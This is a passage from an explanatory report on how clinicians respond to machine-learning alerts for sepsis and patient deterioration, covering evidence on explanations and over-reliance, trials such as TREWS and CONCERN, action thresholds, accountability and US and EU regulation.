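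In each half of the experiment, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home. Of the 23 clinicians, 15 followed the bad advice when it came without an explanation and 11 did when it came with one. The explanation may have reduced over-reliance, but these were different patients, and the one shown with an explanation may have been an easier case.

The list of contributions would not have revealed either mistake. The model assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, but the patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment. One had kidney trouble after chemotherapy because dying tumour cells released their contents into his blood.

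The explanations also took effort, and about a third of the clinicians felt less reassured with them than without them. 57% reported no change in their understanding of why the model made wrong recommendations, and 17% said they understood less. Yet 91% had said beforehand that an explanation for the individual patient was important.

### Newer evidence

Research since 2025 hasn't settled whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with showing uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, researchers reported that these features improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the model too much. Both kinds of effect appeared in at least seven studies.

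These counts don't show how large the effects were. Of the 140 studies in the review, most concerned diagnosis, often from images, and 86% reported a positive finding, which suggests that researchers tend to measure outcomes on which their systems do well. One study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations found that clinicians made better decisions with explanations. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* also mixed good and bad advice, about antidepressants, but explanations didn't protect clinicians from the bad advice.

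*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added. As in Michigan, the prediction mattered much more than the explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, has a more hopeful result. When readers can check an explanation against the image, as with the marks that the lung radiologists zoomed in on, they don't have to take it on trust.

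Later studies support the older experimental finding that explanations don't reliably keep people from acting on a wrong prediction. They give less support to the claim that explanations usually make over-reliance worse. The effect seems to depend on the format of the explanation, the task and the kind of mistake, and hardly any of the evidence concerns alerts that nurses receive while doing other work.

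### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to do what people want from them for decisions about a single patient. Most of these methods are post hoc: separate software works out the reasons after the model has produced its score. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* states more bluntly that such methods can't provide the real reasons behind one patient's prediction.

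If a nurse sees an odd item at the top of an explanation's list, she can't tell whether the model has made a mistake or the explanation describes the model badly. She can't rely on a sensible list either, because a misleading explanation can make a bad model look sound. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients it hasn't seen, including patients at other hospitals. They advise against requiring explanations.

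*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) sets out the arguments from 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, and no trend over time. Those who put accuracy first compare models to drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. Critics answer that a model's results transfer less well to new settings than a drug's. For example, a model for diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

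Blackman and Veerapen think developers can address this problem better by disclosing how they built and tested a model than by explaining each output. A clinician can then check whether the training data included patients like theirs, while a model with sensible-looking explanations can still fail at a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen also object that many arguments for explanations treat the model as though it decided alone. That objection applies well to alerts, since a nurse can examine the patient whatever the software shows.

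Another reply is that the need for an explanation varies. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reports arguments that the need grows with the stakes and with how much the software does by itself, and shrinks when no expert help would otherwise be available.

Much of this dispute depends on what the explanation is for. If a doctor uses it to justify an operation, it has to give the model's actual reasons, and Ghassemi and colleagues have a strong case. But an explanation that only suggests what to check doesn't have to match the model's calculation. Validating the model won't show whether such a suggestion helps, so the hospital has to test that with its own staff.

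### A test with 40 alerts

A hospital could first run the model silently for a few months, so that nobody acts on its alerts, then pick 20 alerts that turned out to be right and 20 that turned out to be wrong. All 40 should concern patients whose notes from the time suggest that staff weren't worried. The wrong alerts should be the model's own mistakes, because invented mistakes tend to be too obvious. For some of the wrong alerts, the explanation should contain a clue to the mistake, such as an oxygen reading that doesn't fit the others. For the rest, it should look entirely reasonable.

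Staff then respond to each alert, seeing either the display alone or the display plus the explanation. Each person sees every alert once, in random order, with explanations on half of them. A colleague sees the same alerts with explanations on the other half. This avoids the problem in the COVID-19 experiment, where the explained cases were different patients and always came last.

Here is how the results might look after a pair of colleagues has covered all 40 alerts in both versions.

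| | Display alone | Display plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts followed (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong alerts followed (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Acceptance: all alerts followed | 18 of 40 (45%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Correct decisions: right alerts followed, wrong ones dismissed | 26 of 40 (65%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Over-reliance: wrong alerts followed | 30% | 60% |
| Under-reliance: right alerts dismissed | 40% | 20% |

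Correct decisions fell from 65% to 60% with the explanation, although acceptance alone would make it look like a success, as in the earlier example with 100 alerts. With the display alone, staff dismissed eight right alerts and 14 wrong ones. If they had followed a random half of those, they would have followed 16 right alerts and 13 wrong ones in total, almost exactly as many as they did with the explanation.

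The explanation does worse on a real ward, where most alerts are wrong. The invented ward at 95% specificity had 12 correct alerts and 49 false ones. If staff there behaved as they did in the test, correct decisions would drop from 68% with the display alone to 48% with the explanation. They would respond to about six more false alerts for each extra patient they helped, which would take about an hour at ten minutes an alert. Some hospitals would gladly spend that hour to catch one more deteriorating patient, so the explanation shouldn't be judged only by the share of correct decisions. But telling staff to respond more often might achieve the same thing without an explanation.

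The hospital also has to define what counts as following an alert. Checking on a patient with an 8% risk is sensible even if he turns out to be fine, so that shouldn't count as over-reliance. A better definition might be calling a doctor or starting treatment. The test should record quick bedside checks separately, along with how long staff took to decide on them.

Time pressure is harder to imitate. The doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment took about 83 seconds per case on a computer, so 40 alerts would fit into an hour. In the simulation suite, the researchers allowed seven minutes per patient, so 40 patients would take more than four and a half hours. A reasonable compromise is to run all 40 alerts on a computer, with a time limit and a second task such as checking drug doses, and then repeat a few in a simulated ward with alarms and interruptions.

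The hospital would need about 350 decisions on wrong alerts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 40%. Each person contributes ten, so it would need at least 35 people, and probably more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The group should include night staff and newly qualified nurses as well as the enthusiasts who helped design the screen.

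Strong and colleagues recommend combining ratings of trust, records of what people do, and measures of whether they rely on the model when it is right. Of the 57 studies in their review that measured trust, 41 asked people to report their own trust, 17 observed behaviour and only six checked whether trust matched the model's accuracy. In the 40-alert test, staff could rate their confidence after each decision. If the explanation makes them equally confident about right and wrong alerts, the hospital should worry, even if staff like the explanation.

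### What to record after launch

Staff may behave differently once the alerts are real and the novelty has worn off, so the hospital needs to keep recording the same things on the ward.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The score, the model version, and the display and explanation that staff saw | Whether an update changed the reasons as well as the scores |
| When staff opened the alert and the explanation, and for how long | Whether anyone reads the explanation, and whether it delays the bedside check |
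| What staff did, including dismissing the alert or asking for senior help | How often they follow alerts |
| What happened to the patient, including after a dismissed alert | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
| The person's role, the shift and the number of earlier alerts | Whether some groups rely on the model too much or stop responding |

The patient's outcome is the hardest of these to interpret. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and treatment prevents the arrest, the record will show an alert with no arrest, which looks like a false alarm. Clinicians who haven't seen the explanation should therefore review a sample of charts and judge whether each patient was getting worse. The hospital could also show the explanation for a random half of alerts during the first months. Outcomes would be equally hard to interpret in both halves, so a difference between them could still be attributed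 to the explanation.

A test should also track how often clinicians follow alerts after each wrong one. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust fell sharply once people had seen a model make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected. A nurse who called a surgeon because of a persuasive explanation about bleeding, and then had to tell the surgeon that the cuff fitted badly, may ignore the next such explanation when it is true.

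## Acting on the alert and answering for the decision

A nurse who receives an alert usually has more options than treating the patient or doing nothing. She can look at him, repeat his vital signs, ask for a blood test, call a doctor, wait an hour, or dismiss the alert and write down why. Some of these waste very little time and do very little harm if the alert is wrong, so she can do them on much weaker evidence than she would need to give a drug.

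### How much risk justifies which action

Suppose that acting on a patient who really is deteriorating does a certain amount of good, and acting on one who is fine does a certain amount of harm. Action is worthwhile on average when the risk times the benefit is greater than the chance that he is fine times the harm. Rearranging this gives a threshold:

act when risk > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so any unit will do. The numbers in this table are invented.

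| Action | Cost if the patient is fine | Harm | Benefit | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the vital signs on the next round | Two minutes, with no interruption | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Go to the bedside now | A few minutes away from other patients | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Order a blood test | A needle, a laboratory fee and perhaps a false lead | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Call a doctor to the bedside | Another patient waits for the doctor | 1 | 4 | 20% |
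| Start a treatment with serious side effects | The side effects, which staff may be unable to reverse | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A nurse who estimated her patient's risk at 1% should raise that estimate to about 11% after an alert based entirely on new evidence. None of the actions in the table was worth taking at 1%, but at 11% she should go and see him. A blood test is also only just justified, and the treatment isn't. If he looks unwell, his risk rises to about 30% and she should call a doctor. If he looks well, it falls to about 4%, which still justifies taking another set of vital signs on the next round.

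She can therefore go to the bedside before she has rationalised the alert. She needs to know what it predicts and over what period, but seeing the patient is one way to find out whether to believe it. The Toronto account puts understanding and rationalising before action, which makes sense before giving a drug but not before a check that takes less time than reading the chart.

The thresholds change with the circumstances. If the nurse would have to leave a patient who is struggling to breathe, going to the other bedside might do three times as much harm. The threshold would then be 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%, so a risk of 11% would no longer be enough and she should send a colleague instead. Frequent alerts also raise the threshold, because each check takes time from patients who are already waiting. The rule assumes that the model is well calibrated. If patients with a predicted risk of 8% deteriorate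 only 2% of the time, a hospital that follows the table will send nurses to many bedsides unnecessarily.

Early treatment of sepsis can have a large benefit. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites research in which each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was associated with a 4% to 7% increase in adults' risk of death. A doctor could therefore reasonably start antibiotics when the risk of sepsis is well below 50%. The review also argues that an alert should lead staff to reassess the patient and watch more closely, but should never automatically trigger antibiotics or an invasive procedure. These positions are compatible because a doctor who has examined the patient and still suspects an infection has more evidence than the alert alone provided.

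Waiting can suit a risk spread over 12 hours, provided the nurse decides when she will check the patient again. But if the model predicts a cardiac arrest within minutes, waiting for clearer signs may leave no time to prevent it. Dismissing an alert means waiting with no plan to check again, so it needs a better reason than "he looks fine". A normal oxygen reading after she has refitted a loose probe would be enough.

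### What staff did with sepsis alerts

Many staff say that alerts change little. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) reports the University of Pennsylvania survey, in which only 30% of nurses and 9% of providers (doctors and others who can prescribe) said a sepsis alert had changed the patient's care. When asked about the alert at six hours, 42% of nurses and 16% of providers said they had found it helpful. The researchers concluded that staff generally had a poor opinion of the system.

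It's hard to say whether nine percent is too low, because leaving care unchanged may be correct if the doctor is already treating the patient or examines him and finds nothing wrong. The outcomes don't suggest that staff were ignoring a highly effective tool, but they don't show that it was useless either. Giannini (2019) reports that the Pennsylvania algorithm missed many cases but raised few false alarms, and that its alerts had a modest effect on care. Patients who went to intensive care got there sooner, but deaths did not differ significantly.

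In a summary of a 2015 study of an earlier sepsis alert, Chen, a critical-care doctor, reports that staff changed the patient's care after about half of the alerts. They mostly monitored more closely or ordered basic tests, which are among the low-effort actions near the top of the table. The same staff were sceptical of the alert and didn't think it helped. A nurse who checks on a patient, finds him well and returns to other work may tell a researcher that nothing changed, even though the alert was meant to prompt that check.

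The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model that Johns Hopkins runs in five hospitals, provides a much larger record of what staff did. When it raises an alert, a doctor or other provider can open the analysis and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) analysed two years of these entries in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*. TREWS flagged 6.7% of 469,419 hospital visits and stays, including 82% of those in which the patient had sepsis. Providers evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. Earlier systems typically got a response to 6–45% of their alerts, or needed dedicated staff to review them.

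Providers confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the providers were right, judged by a definition of sepsis that the researchers later applied to the records.

| | Sepsis according to the records | No sepsis according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Provider confirmed the alert | 5,388 | about 5,300 |
| Provider dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

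Providers dismissed about 29% of the correct alerts and confirmed about a quarter of the false ones. These rates roughly correspond to under-reliance and over-reliance, measured in practice rather than in an experiment. But some apparent mistakes may have been good decisions. A provider who entered "no sepsis" may have been right at the time if sepsis developed later. And because the definition of sepsis required organ dysfunction, an alert could be counted as false if early treatment prevented that dysfunction.

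Henry and colleagues also studied when providers dismissed correct alerts. Their sample was 2,463 patients with sepsis who had a prompt evaluation and went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Providers had dismissed 712 of these alerts. They were more likely to do so if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was very ill in other ways, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Providers were therefore more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient didn't look septic, even though they most needed the alert in those cases.

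Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The alert may not have caused this difference, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert and order antibiotics at about the same time, and might have ordered them just as early without it.

The best-known claim about TREWS is that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours. It comes from a 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. The claim has the same weakness, because response times were not randomised. Every hospital had the alert, so the researchers could only compare quick responses with slow ones, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

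The pattern of dismissals is a reason for caution. If providers more often dismiss alerts for patients who are very ill, have unusual symptoms or arrive at night, those patients end up in the slow group, and some of them would have done worse regardless of the delay. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded measurements such as blood pressure, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. Suchi Saria, a senior author of the Henry study, is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells this kind of system.

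### Randomised trials

A fairer test randomly assigns some patients' staff to receive the alerts and compares those patients with the rest. Researchers did this for CONCERN, the model that shows a green, yellow or red circle based on how nurses keep records. They randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Liu, who summarised the 2025 trial for doctors, gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64, meaning the risk of dying at any given time was 36% lower. Patients on the CONCERN units also went home sooner.

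This is the strongest evidence so far that warnings of this kind can save lives. The effect is surprisingly large for a warning displayed as a coloured circle. One explanation is that CONCERN gives doctors information they would otherwise miss. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, credits CONCERN with "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

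The clinicians whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed about CONCERN often couldn't see why the frequency of notes or vital signs should predict anything. Some staff in the trial were probably confused about this too, and if so, their confusion didn't prevent the benefit. But because the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, it can't show whether staff would have done better with a clearer explanation, or just as well with only the circle.

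Trials of sepsis alerts have mostly measured how fast patients get treatment. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe a 2022 trial that randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For half of them, the record displayed a sepsis flag and the system notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Because the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist notification together, its results can't separate their effects.

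*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, reports a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. In the group with a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the difference had shrunk to about 5.5 percentage points, which is consistent with the alert mainly speeding up treatment that patients would have received anyway.

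Taj and colleagues found only nine studies, up to May 2026, that compared ordinary care with care in which general medicine staff used a machine-learning system on real patients or cases. Treatment and diagnosis generally improved. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of them was randomised, and it tested a system that reads heart tracings. The nine don't include the CONCERN trial, which would have made the evidence on deaths look stronger. Randomised trials provide much stronger evidence that sepsis alerts speed up antibiotics than that they reduce deaths.

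### Nurses between the model and the doctor

Some researchers and hospitals have concluded that explanations matter less than proof that the model works locally, training, and a trusted person who passes on the warning. The best case for this view is Sepsis Watch at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Its model is a neural network, which nobody can read the way they would read a points table. The nurses who review its alerts and talk to the emergency physicians came from the rapid response team, which already dealt with deteriorating patients.

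In interviews for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the physicians and nurses said they were unfamiliar with machine learning. Their trust depended mostly on whether they saw that the system was right about their own patients and whether they found it helpful. The Toronto clinicians said similar things would keep them using a tool. The interviews also revealed problems, including gaps in what staff knew about the programme and in how information reached them.

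According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers have linked the programme to faster antibiotic treatment and other improvements in care, but it required extensive infrastructure and coordination. They also describe a remote sepsis service in five emergency departments, with automated monitoring, nurse navigators and specialists available by video or phone. The share of patients who received every required step of sepsis care rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Neither programme had a randomised comparison group, and both changed several things at once.

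The largest study of the approach comes from 19 US hospitals that introduced a deterioration model at different times, with nurses working remotely to review its hourly scores. Taj and colleagues report that, after an alert, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that hadn't yet started. The staggered introduction helps separate the program's effect from other improvements over the years, which should have reached both groups, but the hospitals didn't start in a random order.

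At another hospital system, the alert goes to the bedside nurse, who decides whether to tell the doctor. The hospital chose nurses partly because they open patients' charts so often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time, and would see the alert only after opening the right chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and that those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The nurses presumably passed on the more convincing alerts, so it would help to know what happened to the patients whose alerts were not passed on. Deaths fell after the system was introduced, but the study compared periods before and after, so other changes may have contributed.

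TREWS is the main counterexample. Its alerts go straight to the providers treating the patient, without a dedicated nurse, and those providers evaluated 89% of the alerts. Henry and colleagues think hospitals would find it hard to provide dedicated staff if they started monitoring many conditions at once. They suggest that providers responded so often because TREWS was accurate, raised few alerts, fitted into the record system and gave some explanation by showing the context of each alert, though they didn't test TREWS without that explanation.

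The evidence that experience matters is better. Providers who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were 22% more likely than others to evaluate the next one promptly. Henry and colleagues suggest letting staff practise on simulated alerts, which is sensible, although providers who answered the first alert may already have been more inclined to answer alerts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2025) looked at 31 recent papers on bringing such tools into practice. Across the earlier reviews among them, extra work and disrupted routines were frequent obstacles, and useful output often helped. In one of those reviews, on pathology, staff needed either more confidence in a system or an understanding of how well it performs, both of which a hospital can provide without explaining any single result.

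Local validation takes work. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes a Utrecht team's attempt to bring an American septic-shock score to a Dutch intensive care unit. The team ran into differences in the patients, the available measurements and how to define the outcome. A Dutch nurse could not have learned about any of these differences from an explanation of an individual alert.

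None of these studies compares using a trusted nurse to relay unexplained alerts with giving doctors explanations but no such nurse. They do show that hospitals can improve care with models that staff don't fully understand, which seriously challenges the view that explanation is essential. But the nurse still has to decide which alerts to pass on and what to tell the doctor. If she says only that the model raised an alert, the doctor will ask why. She therefore takes on part of the doctor's need for an explanation, though she has more time to look for one.

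### When doctors improve on poor advice

Studies that count only accepted and dismissed outputs can miss a third response. In the October 2026 preprint *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested how 228 US critical care physicians used advice on treating patients with known sepsis. The advice was often poor, and the experiment did not test alerts.

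The model recommends fluids and vasopressors based on which treatments similar past patients survived with. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but that advantage seemed to disappear in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers then built the experiment from six complex cases. Each physician decided four to six of them online, one without advice and the rest with one of three kinds of advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that patient.

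| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Does not apply |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences between the other two kinds of advice and no advice. The only clear difference between the kinds of advice was that a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid.

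This seems to be because physicians adapted the advice. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step from the recommended one. For example, a physician might accept the fluids but change the vasopressor. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 21% of the time, compared with 49% without advice. When it was poor, they did so 39% of the time, compared with 26% without advice, though this increase could be due to chance. With poor advice, the neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

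Physicians sometimes relied too much on the recommendations. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 27% of the time, up from 8% without advice, and the increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or bad. But a recommendation they disagreed with could also make them reconsider. One wrote that it made them think longer about the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments described reconsidering in this way, so this evidence is weak. The participants were also mostly academics who had agreed to take part in a study about AI, and they had no other patients waiting.

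A clinician can respond to an alert in ways that fall between following it and dismissing it. Suppose an alert prompts a nurse to call the emergency team. She might instead measure the patient's vital signs every 15 minutes and ask the ward doctor to come within the hour. If the software lets her record only "accepted" or "dismissed", the hospital won't learn that she did something more sensible than either. TREWS has a similar drawback. It prompts providers to record whether the patient has sepsis, so a doctor who isn't sure but orders a blood test has to pick one answer.

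### Who answers for the decision

In the studies that Draeger and colleagues reviewed, nurses and doctors saw machine-learning alerts as support and mostly accepted that the decision was their responsibility. They also valued alerts more when they came with a specific intervention. But the more specific the recommended intervention, the harder it is for a nurse to justify doing something else, even though she will still have to answer for the result.

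A clinician's decision should be judged by what she could have known at the time. With a risk of 11%, about eight of nine such patients will be fine. A doctor who examines one of them, finds nothing and plans another check in an hour hasn't made a mistake just because that patient later does badly. A nurse who had time to check on her patient but never did is harder to defend, even if the patient does well. In many countries, a negligence case similarly depends, roughly, on whether a competent colleague could have acted the same way in the same situation.

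The action thresholds help here because they separate the decision to examine a patient from the decision to treat. A clinician should not have to defend giving only a bedside check to a patient with an 11% risk. Starting a dangerous treatment at the same risk on the alert alone would be very hard to defend. The alert is enough reason to examine the patient, but the clinician needs findings from the bedside to justify the treatment.

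A useful note takes a line or two, such as "Alert 14:10, risk 8%. Seen 14:15. Cuff too large, pressure 128 with correct cuff, pain 7 out of 10. Painkiller given, recheck 15:00." A colleague can see from it what the nurse found and what would change her mind, which "Alert noted, patient stable" leaves out. Recording checks that could have come out differently also makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards. Requiring even a short note for every alert would be a mistake on a ward with many false alerts, since staff would soon paste in the same sentence each time. A hospital could require notes only for the highest scores, or when a nurse dismisses an alert without seeing the patient.

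The hospital also has to answer for its part, because it chose the model and the alert threshold and decides how many patients each nurse has. If a nurse overlooks a correct alert because it was her thirtieth that night, reviewers who ask only why she didn't click on it will miss most of the explanation. Managers should be able to show that they tested the model on their own patients, trained the people who receive its alerts, and checked what happened to patients after staff dismissed alerts.

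### What US and EU rules require

US law treats some decision-support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. To be exempt under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software must meet several conditions. For example, it must let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a continuous heart tracing.

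The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in guidance it issued in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but companies generally plan with it in mind. In the FDA's view, a clinician facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. The 2022 version gave software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. A warning of cardiac arrest within minutes would be an even clearer example. Listing the reasons for the warning on the screen wouldn't make the software exempt, because the nurse would still have no time to examine them.

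Authorisation as a medical device doesn't settle whether an alert helps patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the example of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA has authorised. It combines 22 measurements and had an AUC of 0.81 at hospitals that weren't part of its development group. Such figures don't show faster treatment or better survival, according to the review.

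The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts more weight on the people using the system. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Those people must also be aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

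These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until then, hospitals in the EU have to follow the existing rules on medical devices.

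The Act requires that staff be able to interpret the output, which is close to what the Toronto researchers called understanding. It doesn't prescribe feature attribution or any other method, and a clear display with good training might satisfy much of the requirement. Human oversight also requires enough staff, because a night nurse with 12 patients may have full authority to override an alert but no time to find out whether she should.
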